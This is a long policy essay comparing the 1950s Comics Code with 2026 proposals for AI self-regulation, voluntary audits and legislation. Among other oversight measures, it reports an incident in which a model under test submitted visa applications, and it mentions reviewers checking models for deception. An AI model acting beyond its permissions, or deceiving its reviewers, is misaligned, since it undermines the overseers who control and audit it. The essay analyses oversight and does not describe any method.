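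Hassabis also expects companies to want the status of Frontier Lab, which he says would carry "significant prestige". The status may carry prestige, but a developer would earn it by building a powerful model, before any reviewer had found the model safe, whereas the comics seal went to issues that had passed review. Prestige also didn't persuade Dell, which already had a good reputation, to join the Comics Code.

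After a release, labs would work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities that emerged. That would help less with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as a self-regulator modelled on the one for brokers and investment firms. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the organisation by the end of the year or early in 2027.

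Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted a federally supervised body, as Hassabis had proposed. That plan depended on a new executive order, and it stalled when a draft, apparently not the one officials pulled in May, failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the plans, so it may reflect the companies' view of who was to blame. Still, it is consistent with Trump's continued opposition to federal AI legislation that year and his praise of the companies for policing themselves.

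Stan reports that the Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It might therefore never test a model itself. Murphy's staff read the comics pages themselves, but the Authority could work more like an accounting board, which tells auditors how to work and leaves the checking to them. This would be cheaper than Hassabis's version, which would have its own researchers and computers, and it could start sooner. But the results would depend heavily on which auditors the Authority certified and how much they could see.

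FINRA is an odd model for a body with no government behind it. The law requires most US brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without those features, it would be an association that an industry sets up, pays for and can leave. In that respect, the reported plan is much closer to the CMAA than to FINRA.

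As far as has been reported, the companies have not settled what the Authority could do to a developer that ignored its standards. The planning group included only three companies, and neither Meta nor xAI, which also develop frontier models, was one of them. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but by early December the companies do not seem to have announced a launch, a leader or any new members.

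### The Joint Commitment

Five days after The Information's report, the White House obtained a different promise, the Joint Commitment, from a larger group. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is best known for AI chips. Trump also signed. Later White House statements list SpaceX as the signatory because xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

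Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
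2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This differs somewhat from release review because the auditor assesses the company's controls, and could finish without anyone outside the company testing a particular model. The quoted text also doesn't require an audit before a release. A comparable scheme in 1954 would have had each publisher hire someone to confirm that its editors were reading the scripts. That could be quite useful if the editors had a good standard, but nearly useless if they agreed with William Gaines that a drawing of a severed head was acceptable as long as the head was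 held low enough.

Events at OpenAI suggest why a company might need more than its own safety team. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, about a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack set off much of the autumn's concern about AI safety, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over it. According to the report, OpenAI staff had raised worries about the security of its models months before the hack, and the company had ignored them. If that is accurate, people inside the company had spotted the problem but lacked someone with the power to make executives listen. The fourth layer addresses this more directly than the third, provided that the board committee really is independent.

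Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it came with no enforcement mechanism. Duball also quotes him as saying that these models are so complex that outsiders have great difficulty getting into them. That's a fair point about the state of the science, but an awkward one because the agreement relies on outside auditors. Zuckerberg described the commitment to reporters as "a start."

The September text set no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is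 to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

The order is a little strange, because the auditors could arrive a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. They may also face six different standards, since the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The last item is worded more weakly than the others, in that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

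The task force has also begun to give its own instructions, telling AI companies in October to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the instruction to an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model in testing submitted visa applications. Officials could learn from such reports about behaviour that a pre-release review had missed or, as in this case, behaviour that occurred before a model was ready for release.

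A few days later, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", making it broader than the NSA's test. The task force has 120 days from that date to work out how the government should handle AI. Its deadline falls in mid-February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' January deadlines.

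## Four views of what the Comics Code shows

People have argued about the Comics Code since the publishers announced it, and many of the same arguments have come up again over AI. Hardly anyone has compared the two cases in print. The main exception, a short 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, is about how companies train models, not release review. Hassabis, Bill Gates and others now arguing over AI self-regulation don't seem to have said anything about comics, so pairing them with the publishers and critics of the 1950s is an inference from how they reason.

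Opinions fall roughly into four overlapping views. For example, someone could consistently think that the Code both ruined good comics and failed to protect children.

### Industry review can do the work of a law with less damage

Mitchell's *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* quotes John Goldwater, the CMAA's president, explaining that most publishers had joined to "clean up" the few "that were giving comic books a bad name". If he was right, the industry needed a way to discipline those few, and a trade association could do that without the state deciding what anyone was allowed to print.

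The publishers made large claims for the system. The Comics Magazine Association of America's *The Comics Code of 1954* says in its preamble that they had given strong powers to "an independent code authority", and predicts that the Code will become "a landmark in the history of self-regulation". Charles Murphy promised "the strongest code of ethics adopted by a mass media industry". The Boy Scouts and the American Legion endorsed his office in its first year.

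The best argument for the Code was probably that the alternative was legislation. In February 1955 the chairman of a New York legislative committee proposed writing the Code's provisions into state law. Murphy refused to support him and asked for "a little understanding" while his office was still developing. The committee later recommended a bill to ban the word "crime" from comic book titles, with a penalty of a year in prison, a $500 fine or both. The bill passed, and the governor signed it that May. The Code only limited the size of the word. A publisher who broke the Code could lose the seal, and with it most of the market, but would not go to jail. The publishers could also amend the Code themselves at a meeting.

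The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has taken a similar line on AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for a light-touch federal law. Cato's position is therefore compatible with legislation that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation.

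An article in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argues that fast-moving industries should write their own rules. It quotes the legal scholar Aram Gavoor's complaint that "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". The argument is plausible for AI, where a test can be out of date within months. But the Code is a poor example of it, because the publishers could have changed their rules at any time and waited more than sixteen years to do so.

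OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stresses coordination. A developer that slows down to test a model may lose ground to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to want the others bound by the same rules. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman welcomed the idea of companies working together to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". Goldwater had a similar problem when Dell stayed out of the CMAA, and he accused it of "shirking its public responsibility".

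Hassabis only partly belongs here, because his voluntary stage is a trial run for compulsory review. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published that July, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, wanted to skip such a stage and start with a federal agency that could block a model's release. Anthropic has since joined the planning of the Standards Authority and signed the Joint Commitment, so supporting a voluntary scheme doesn't show that someone thinks it is enough.

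The AI executives also differ from Goldwater in what they say about their own products. Goldwater was defending comics he considered mostly wholesome, and Murphy had never come across a child whose crimes he could blame on them. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all warn that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. If they believe this, they have a reason besides keeping legislators away to want a review that works. Their companies are also in a race, which gives them a reason to want the review to be quick.

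### Industry review suppresses good work and favours established firms

William Gaines called the Code "what our forefathers came to America to escape" in a questionnaire he sent to distributors in the autumn of 1954. He had already told his readers that, with censorship now a fact, EC looked forward to "an immediate drop in the crime and juvenile delinquency rate". When he finally joined the CMAA, he said he had to choose between closing his offices and joining "this censorship body".

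Gaines is an awkward spokesman for free expression. Mitchell reports that in the same autumn he was saying EC would stay out of the association unless it adopted a code that eliminated crime and horror comics altogether. He had just cancelled his own, so a total ban would have done him no further harm and would have hurt his competitors. He may have been bluffing or trying to look respectable, but that demand is hard to reconcile with the line about the forefathers.

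The ACLU, which did not sell comics, had a more consistent argument. It considered variety of ideas more important than competition in trade, so it thought uniform standards across an industry were worse than an ordinary business cartel. It also pointed out that local citizens' groups were watching distributors and would use a seal to decide which comics to complain about. Distributors who wanted to avoid complaints would then refuse any comic without the seal, even if nobody had read it, so an unusual comic could disappear without anyone involved being a zealot.

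Nyberg questions one of the supposed advantages of private review on legal grounds. A publisher can challenge a censorship law in court under the First Amendment, which restrains the government, but she writes that there is "little legal recourse" against the rules of an entire industry. She thinks the Code kept comics from telling stories for different audiences, and she calls even the looser 1971 version a lost opportunity because it still treated comics as a medium for children.

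Nyberg wrote her history for the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund (CBLDF), which holds the same view more strongly. CBLDF's *The Comics Code* traces the Code to a "moral panic" and says the resulting self-regulation often involved censorship. Elsewhere, CBLDF counts the Code years among "the darkest periods of comic book history". The Fund exists to defend comics in court, so it can't be expected to be neutral. It has also owned the Code's seal since 2011, when the CMAA donated the rights as it dissolved.

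Fortnow applied this lesson to AI in *Comic Book Alignment* (Computational Complexity, 2023). He began reading comics in the 1970s, found most of them bland and gave them up in high school. In college in the 1980s, a friend got him reading them again with series such as *Watchmen*, which appeared without the Code's seal. Talk of AI "alignment" reminded him of the Code. He granted that there was "not a direct parallel" between comic book writers and language models, but thought that in both cases, if you enforce a collection of values, "you will get blander, less interesting output". He concluded that alignment has a drawback people should recognise, not that all alignment is bad.

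One reader replied with a remark by Stan Lee, the Marvel writer and editor, who said he knew young people were reading his comics and didn't think he would have written them differently without a Code. The remark is decent evidence about Lee but weaker evidence about writers who wanted to reach adults, since they had little reason to work in comics while the Code was in force. Fortnow's evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of one comics reader's taste at two different ages.

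The comparison also fits some AI safety work better than the rest. Training a chatbot to avoid certain subjects affects much of what it writes, much as the Code affected every page of a romance comic, but a release review that checks whether a model can break into a computer network needn't affect how the model writes. Fortnow's warning would apply to release review if reviewers began to judge a model's opinions or manners, and none of the current arrangements obviously requires this.

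The complaint about established firms is separate. Staying outside the Code hurt even Dell, the largest publisher. Its owner, George Delacorte, said people had begun to suggest Dell's comics were "bad" because they had no seal. Dell responded in March 1955 by printing in its comics a "Pledge to Parents" that offered its own trademark as a guarantee of wholesome entertainment. A publisher that few parents had heard of could hardly have done the same.

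Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the corresponding charge in September 2026, when he accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. eNCA quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails but disputing who should write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Both Gomez, who runs a smaller competitor, and the companies he accused have an interest in who writes the rules.

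Axios explains how even well-meant rules could have this effect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". This is Axios's own analysis, and it names no open-source developer who makes the argument. Defenders of open-weight models could add that, because nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, a cautious reviewer would probably demand more evidence before approving it than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The extra caution might be justified, but it would burden developers who often give their models away and have less money to spend on passing tests.

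### Industry review is too weak and delays law

Fredric Wertham, who had done more than anyone to bring the Code about, despised it. He called it a "publicity stunt" and a "cover-up continuation of the cruelty-for-fun education of children". In *It's Still Murder*, an April 1955 article for the *Saturday Review*, he denied that the Code was toning comics down, criticised some of its provisions, and reprinted panels to support his case. He thought a comic without the seal was now "far safer" for a child than one with it. This was true in a narrow sense, because Dell published most of the unsealed comics.

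One of Wertham's examples was the cover of an approved issue of *Lorna, the Jungle Girl*, on which howling dark-skinned warriors were about to attack a white woman in a bathing suit and a handsome white man. He saw in it "the same corruption with sexiness, violence and race prejudice" as in the comics of a year earlier. The Code had rules on all three subjects, so either the reviewers had missed the cover or they interpreted the rules much more leniently than he did.

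Wertham's deeper objection was that the Code diverted an alarmed public from taking substantial action. He had asked the senators for a legal limit on sales to children, and the publishers had offered a stamp of approval instead. The industry did use the Code to ask for time, as when Goldwater and Murphy pleaded with New York's legislators to "hold their fire" until self-regulation had received a fair trial. The legislators praised the CMAA's goals but decided that a voluntary body could not achieve them, so they passed their bills.

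David Finn was a less expected critic, because his public relations firm had advised the association behind the 1948 code. Mitchell quotes his verdict that the industry had got itself out of trouble "without coming to grips with the basic social issues" that its business raised. Finn thought the publishers had won, because the Code let them go on distributing the same basic material. That claim is too strong for horror comics, but it is a useful warning that a company can solve its problem with the public without fixing what the public objected to.

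Several people said much the same about AI in September 2026, as the Standards Authority and the Joint Commitment took shape. Stan reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who spent years on the companies' side of such arguments, among the critics of industry self-policing. Senator Bernie Sanders said that technology leaders could not be trusted to keep their pledges, so "we need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry".

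Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, is more specific about what should replace voluntary promises. Duball quotes his view that the only way to reduce AI's harms to Americans is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among frontier developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. On this reasoning, an audit that a company can fail without penalty won't change what it does, but a lawsuit might.

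Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects mainly to AI companies setting the terms. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the agreement leaves them "free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight". Before the signing, he had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for making sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

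Others would keep some self-regulation but back it with law. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) draws on finance, where self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA already exist, and gives them a narrow role that cannot replace public oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the new agreement needs either binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Hassabis's plan includes federal oversight from the start, so he differs from these critics mostly over how long the companies' compliance should remain voluntary.

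It is harder to prove that a voluntary review delayed a better law than to prove that the review was weak. A weak review does some good if the alternative is no review, but it does harm if legislators would otherwise have passed a better law, or if people trust the seal and stop paying attention. When the six companies signed the Joint Commitment, Congress was at an impasse over AI and Trump opposed legislation, so it isn't obvious that the agreement displaced a law at that point.

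### The precedent transfers poorly

The Code may show little about AI. Nobody seems to have argued this at length, so any full statement of the view is a reconstruction. Fortnow comes closest when he remarks that the parallel is not direct, but he still draws it.

The argument starts from a difference in what reviewers examine. Murphy's staff could look at everything a child would see and decide whether it was suitable. A frontier model has no fixed set of pages because it produces something new for each user, so AI reviewers give it tasks to find out what it can do, such as break into a computer or help someone make a pathogen. They can establish as fact whether a break-in worked, whereas Murphy's staff had to use their judgment to decide whether violence was "excessive".

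The evidence of danger also differs. The ACLU noted in 1955 that experts on delinquency held almost every possible opinion about crime comics, including that they helped children by giving them a harmless outlet. It quoted FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, who doubted that removing crime comics would reduce delinquency appreciably. With so little agreement that comics did harm, even a modest loss of good stories was hard to justify. Delaying the release of a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid could be easier to justify, and a month's delay wouldn't suppress an idea in the sense that worried the ACLU.

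If this view is right, the Code supports neither hopeful nor gloomy predictions about AI review. Dull superhero stories are no evidence that capability tests will produce dull models, and the Code's success in removing severed heads from newsstand comics is no evidence that model review will work. If Murphy missed a gruesome panel, some children saw it, but anyone can permanently keep a copy of an open-weight model whose dangerous ability a reviewer missed.

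One problem with dismissing the precedent on these grounds is that judging content and testing capabilities are less distinct than they look. Hassabis wants reviewers to look for signs of deception, and the Joint Commitment covers alignment as well as dangerous abilities. Deciding whether a model meant to mislead someone takes interpretation, and two sensible reviewers could disagree about it as easily as Murphy and Gaines did about a comic. Some of the Code's rules, meanwhile, were objective, since anyone could check whether a title contained the word "horror".

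The other problem is that publishers' reasons for joining the CMAA, paying for its review, obeying it and eventually leaving were mostly commercial and had little to do with stories. AI companies have to make the same kinds of decision whatever their reviewers test for. The difference in subject matter is therefore a strong reason to distrust the Code as a guide to what AI standards should be, but a weaker reason to ignore what happened to the CMAA.

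### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a lively comic or an open-weight model is worth. Much of the rest turns on five questions about how such schemes work:

1. How real is the threat of legislation? Goldwater's defence of the Code assumes that review replaced a worse law, and Wertham's attack assumes that it held off a better one. If no law was likely, both lose much of their force.
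2. Can reviewers tie their rules to demonstrated harm? The ACLU thought that the Code's authors had gone well beyond any harm they could show. The case for treating AI differently depends on testers doing better.
3. Who controls the reviewer? The publishers called their code authority independent while paying for it, and Gomez suspects that the largest AI companies would write rules to suit themselves.
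4. What makes companies comply? Gaines gave in because wholesalers wouldn't carry his comics. Pascal's preference for legal liability reflects a doubt that promises alone can do as much.
5. What happens when members leave? In November 1954 the magazine *Christian Century* wondered how long publishers would keep their resolutions if others ignored the Code and profited. Fortnow was delighted by the comics that eventually escaped the seal, but someone worried about a dangerous model would count the same kind of escape as the failure of the whole scheme.

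## How real the threat of legislation was, and is

Goldwater, who defended the Comics Code, and Wertham, who attacked it, both assumed that a law was coming. Economists and legal scholars have studied how companies behave when they expect a law, and their work offers a way to check that assumption, first for comics and then for AI.

### When a threat makes self-regulation pay

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can head off a law by improving their behaviour somewhat on their own. Organising and lobbying for a law is costly, and people may not bother if they have less to gain from it. The paper tests this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a rough measure of the threat of legislation, and finds that firms released less when membership rose.

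A simple inequality captures the core of the reasoning. Let c be what joint self-regulation costs each company and L what a law would cost it. Let p₀ be the probability of a law if the industry does nothing, and p₁ the probability if it regulates itself. Self-regulation pays when

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose a law would cost each company 100 and self-regulation would cost it 30. If self-regulation cuts the probability of a law from 0.5 to 0.1, it saves each company an expected 40, which is more than it costs. If the probability starts at only 0.3 and falls to 0.1, the expected saving is 20, and the companies would do better to risk the law. With these numbers, they break even at a starting probability of 0.4.

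A single company faces a different calculation. Suppose its departure would raise the probability of a law only from 0.1 to 0.15, because the others would still take part. Leaving costs it an expected 5 and saves it 30, so only a penalty of more than 25 would keep it in. In an industry of ten companies, the one that leaves gains 25 while the other nine lose 5 each, or 45 in all. The nine have good reason to want a penalty for leaving, but the threat of a law can't provide one, because the law would apply to members and non-members alike.

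Suijs and Wielhouwer find a similar problem in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, which models what companies tell investors. In the model, firms that expect stricter rules voluntarily disclose more, but mostly just enough to prevent those rules. In many cases, preventing them requires some firms to disclose more than others, and each firm would rather leave the extra disclosure to the others.

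The number of companies that join also affects how well a scheme persuades outsiders. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This is encouraging for companies, but a little worrying for the public, because a modest programme may reduce the demand for a law without doing much about the problem.

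*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) lists several things that can make a legislator's threat credible, including an earlier commitment, a reputation for following through, and anger. Halfteck, a law professor, also objects to the practice, because a legislator who gets results by threatening a law doesn't need a majority, a president's signature or a statute that can survive in court.

### Writing a law that would survive

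The courts gave comics publishers some protection. New York had convicted Murray Winters, a bookdealer, of possessing copies of a true-crime magazine, *Headquarters Detective*, with intent to sell. He was charged under an 1884 state law covering publications made up mainly of crime news or "stories of deeds of bloodshed, lust or crime". New York's highest court had narrowed the law to stories "so massed" as to incite violent crime. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments three times before ruling that, even with the narrower reading, an honest seller couldn't tell which magazines were illegal. The majority saw nothing of value in these magazines but gave them the same protection as the best literature.

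Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, listed twenty states whose laws the ruling would invalidate, though one turned out to have repealed its law already. Under the majority opinion, states could still punish the sale of objectionable publications if they described them in "apt words". Finding those words was difficult. According to Moore, Nebraska decided in January 1955 to rely on its old obscenity law because a new one might not survive *Winters*. Pennsylvania went ahead with a new law in 1956, while conceding that the link between comics and delinquency was "not capable of statistical demonstration", a phrase that also appears in Frankfurter's dissent.

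Los Angeles County tried twice to restrict comics by law. In September 1948 it banned the sale to under-18s of publications that featured and pictured violent crime. Mitchell's *The "Red-Hot Thrill"* describes how the association behind the 1948 code arranged two convictions as a test case. In December 1949 a state court struck down the ordinance because it was so vague that it might cover a textbook account of Lincoln's assassination.

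The county's second attempt was much more exact. It defined a crime comic as an account of crime told in five or more pictures, listed the crimes, and included those committed by animals. The California Supreme Court rejected it too, in *Katzev v. County of Los Angeles* (1959). The court found no evidence of a "clear and present danger" that crime comics in general would turn children to crime. The ordinance also covered a comic in which Bugs Bunny steals diamonds but exempted true stories, however gruesome, about gangsters such as John Dillinger. Despite the definitions, a dealer still couldn't be sure what counted as an "account" of crime. The judges hinted that a law about how crime was depicted might have a better chance.

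These rulings made a law less likely to last, but had less effect on whether one would pass. Publishers had to care about both, because even a law that was sure to lose in court could cost them more than a year of sales. According to the county, the 1948 ordinance cleared objectionable comics from the areas it covered within ten days. It took fifteen months to overturn.

### A faint threat in Washington and a strong one in the states

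The senators who held the 1954 hearings did not propose a bill. In its March 1955 report, the Senate Judiciary Committee "flatly rejects all suggestions of governmental censorship". It also doubted that censorship worked. Canada had outlawed crime comics in 1949, and they nearly disappeared within about a year. Magazines about love and sex took their place, and then crime comics gradually returned, along with horror comics. Canadian prosecutors couldn't easily reach publishers in the United States, and customs officers didn't want to be censors.

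The senators also saw no need yet for a federal law against tie-in sales, and asked the Attorney General whether antitrust law already covered them. They called the new Code a step in the right direction and promised to report on it again. If it failed, they wrote, "other ways and means must- and will- be found" to protect children. This threat came without a bill, date or penalty, and the same report had ruled out the most obvious measure.

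Congress did pass one relevant law that June. Moore describes it as an extension of the old ban on mailing obscene material, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. It helped states that had banned obscene comics, but set up no federal control of crime or horror comics as such. In December 1956 Senator Kefauver said that public pressure had improved the situation.

New York was a much more serious threat. Its legislature set up a committee on comics in 1949, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Legal and Legislative Efforts in America*. The committee reported in 1950 that it didn't have enough evidence against crime comics and would keep looking. By 1951 it was complaining that many of the worst comics met the industry's 1948 code, and in 1952 it called that code "ineffectual, unworkable". In April 1954 the state banned tie-in sales of obscene publications. A year later,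 after six months of the new Code, it made selling objectionable comics to minors a crime. Time's *Horror Comics (Contd.)* reports that book and newspaper publishers joined the protests because the wording was so loose. New York's legislators had shown over six years that they would follow through, which is the sort of reputation Halfteck has in mind.

Other states moved faster. Moore's chronology lists fourteen states and the territory of Alaska as acting between March and July 1955, though California and Illinois dealt only with tie-in sales. Ten more states followed between 1956 and 1962. Washington State's law came closest to official review. It required anyone selling comics to have a licence, and distributors to send copies of each issue to the state's supervisor of children and youth services. The state's supreme court struck down the licensing part in 1958.

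Most of these laws came after the Code, which counts against both Goldwater and Wertham. About half the states legislated anyway, so the Code neither prevented legislation nor calmed legislators so much that they stopped acting. In the inequality, p₁ for a state law was nowhere near 0.1. Without the Code, more states might have acted, or acted more harshly, but there is little evidence for this. Moore says that Massachusetts held back because the industry was working on its own rules, but dates the decision to before July 1954, when the CMAA didn't yet exist.

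The Code may have affected the content of the laws more than whether they passed. North Dakota's law recommended that police and judges consider the Code and its seal when deciding whether a comic was obscene. This reduced L, the harm from a law, for publishers that belonged to the CMAA, even though the Code had failed to prevent the law. Only members got this benefit, so losing it was a small penalty for leaving.

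### How well the model fits the publishers

The publishers had to decide in the autumn of 1954, before they knew any of this. Given angry senators, a persistent committee in New York and bans in several cities, they could reasonably have guessed a starting probability above 0.4. Boycotts were also already reducing their sales. Suppose p₀ is only 0.3, so that self-regulation saves an expected 20 in legal costs. If it also prevents 15 in lost sales, the total is 35, and a code that costs 30 is worth having.

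The threat of legislation did not affect all publishers equally. Dell published no crime or horror comics, so a law against them would have cost it very little, and it had little reason to pay for protection. For EC, the Code banned much the same comics as a law would have, so complying would have cost almost as much as the law itself, and joining made no sense until wholesalers refused its comics. The threat probably mattered most to publishers such as National, whose comics were fairly mild but could still have been covered by a law as broad as the Los Angeles ordinances, which could have applied to Superman as well as Bugs Bunny.

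Membership also mattered, as it did in the later experiments. In 1948 the U.S. Conference of Mayors said that an association representing less than 75 per cent of an industry would be ineffective. The comics publishers' association at the time represented far less than that, but the CMAA soon included nearly every publisher, though not the largest.

The timing of departures fits the model less well. The review under the 1948 code collapsed in 1950, shortly after the first Los Angeles ordinance fell, as the model would predict. But most members had left by the summer of 1948, when cities were adding bans and the threat was growing. *Katzev* fits even less well. By 1959 the courts had rejected a vague law and a precise one, so publishers had much less to fear. If fear of legislation had been the main thing holding the CMAA together, its members should have started leaving then. The Code lasted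 another half-century, so something else must have kept them in.

### How hard officials may push

Officials could also pressure the trade without passing a law against any particular comic. In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18. In these notices, the commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and pointed out that the police had the list and that it could recommend prosecution. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler of paperbacks, received at least 35 notices. After each one it stopped filling orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops, and a police officer usually called to ask how many it had sent back. Most of the listed titles were magazines such as *Playboy*, but some were horror comics that the state's attorney general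 said weren't legally obscene.

Four publishers sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) that the commission's notices were unconstitutional "informal censorship". Silverstein was free to ignore them only in theory, the Court reasoned, because "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The commission held no hearings before listing a book, and no judge reviewed its lists. The justices also recognized that publishers needed to be able to sue for themselves, because a wholesaler that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while the publisher may lose its whole investment in a book.

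By that standard, Detroit's 1948 campaign looks unlawful, since authorities there threatened to prosecute distributors who kept selling the comics on the city's list. The Senate hearings look different because the senators embarrassed publishers and warned them about the future, but didn't order any wholesaler to drop a title. The Comics Code was a private agreement, so *Bantam Books* would probably have helped a publisher challenge it only if officials had been forcing wholesalers to insist on the seal.

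The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it, offering one of them leniency over unrelated violations. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not use their power over those companies to punish or suppress the group's speech.

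These cases could apply to some AI releases, but probably not to the kind of review now in place. One difficulty is that releasing a model may not count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The parameters of an open-weight model are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so that reasoning only partly applies.

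The other difficulty is that the strength of a legal challenge depends on what officials object to. A company could make a strong argument from *Vullo* if officials hinted that it would lose federal contracts unless it held back a model whose political answers they disliked. The argument would be much weaker if they were worried that the model could break into banks, because their concern would be what the model can do rather than anyone's opinions. Pressure on intermediaries might be easier to challenge. If officials pressured a site such as Hugging Face to remove an open-weight model, the site might give in, as Silverstein did, and the developer would have more reason to sue.

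Neither ruling would stop a senator from warning that Congress will act if AI companies don't. Such a warning is ordinary politics, and there is no statute or order for a judge to review, which is part of what bothers Halfteck about legislative threats. The constitutional limits therefore apply mainly to regulators, prosecutors and the White House.

### The threat facing AI companies

The main reason to doubt the federal threat is that President Trump opposed AI legislation throughout 2026. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, which would almost certainly take many Republican votes. Halfteck argues that legislators can get around a veto by threatening to legislate, but this works only on companies that think the veto might not come. A company that felt sure of a veto could ignore Congress until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

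AI companies would be rash to feel sure that legislation isn't coming. The White House dropped and then revived its executive order on AI within a few weeks, and an alarming incident might change Trump's mind about legislation too. A company that expects to release models in 2029 also has to consider what his successor might do.

The threat of legislation grew when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. They take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. The hearings may matter even if no law follows. In 1954 the senators had no bill, but comics publishers were organising within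 weeks of the hearings.

Congress already has AI bills before it, and at least one company has written its own. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reports that under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

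In the model, companies want to avoid a law, but that may not always hold here. A federal law that replaced several state laws with one mild set of rules might save a company money, which would make L negative. Such a company would have no reason to use voluntary review to keep Congress from acting, though it might still want a good record of voluntary review to support the case for mild rules.

As with comics, the states have moved first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check what they say. The paper says SB 53 should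 generate evidence for later laws and "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

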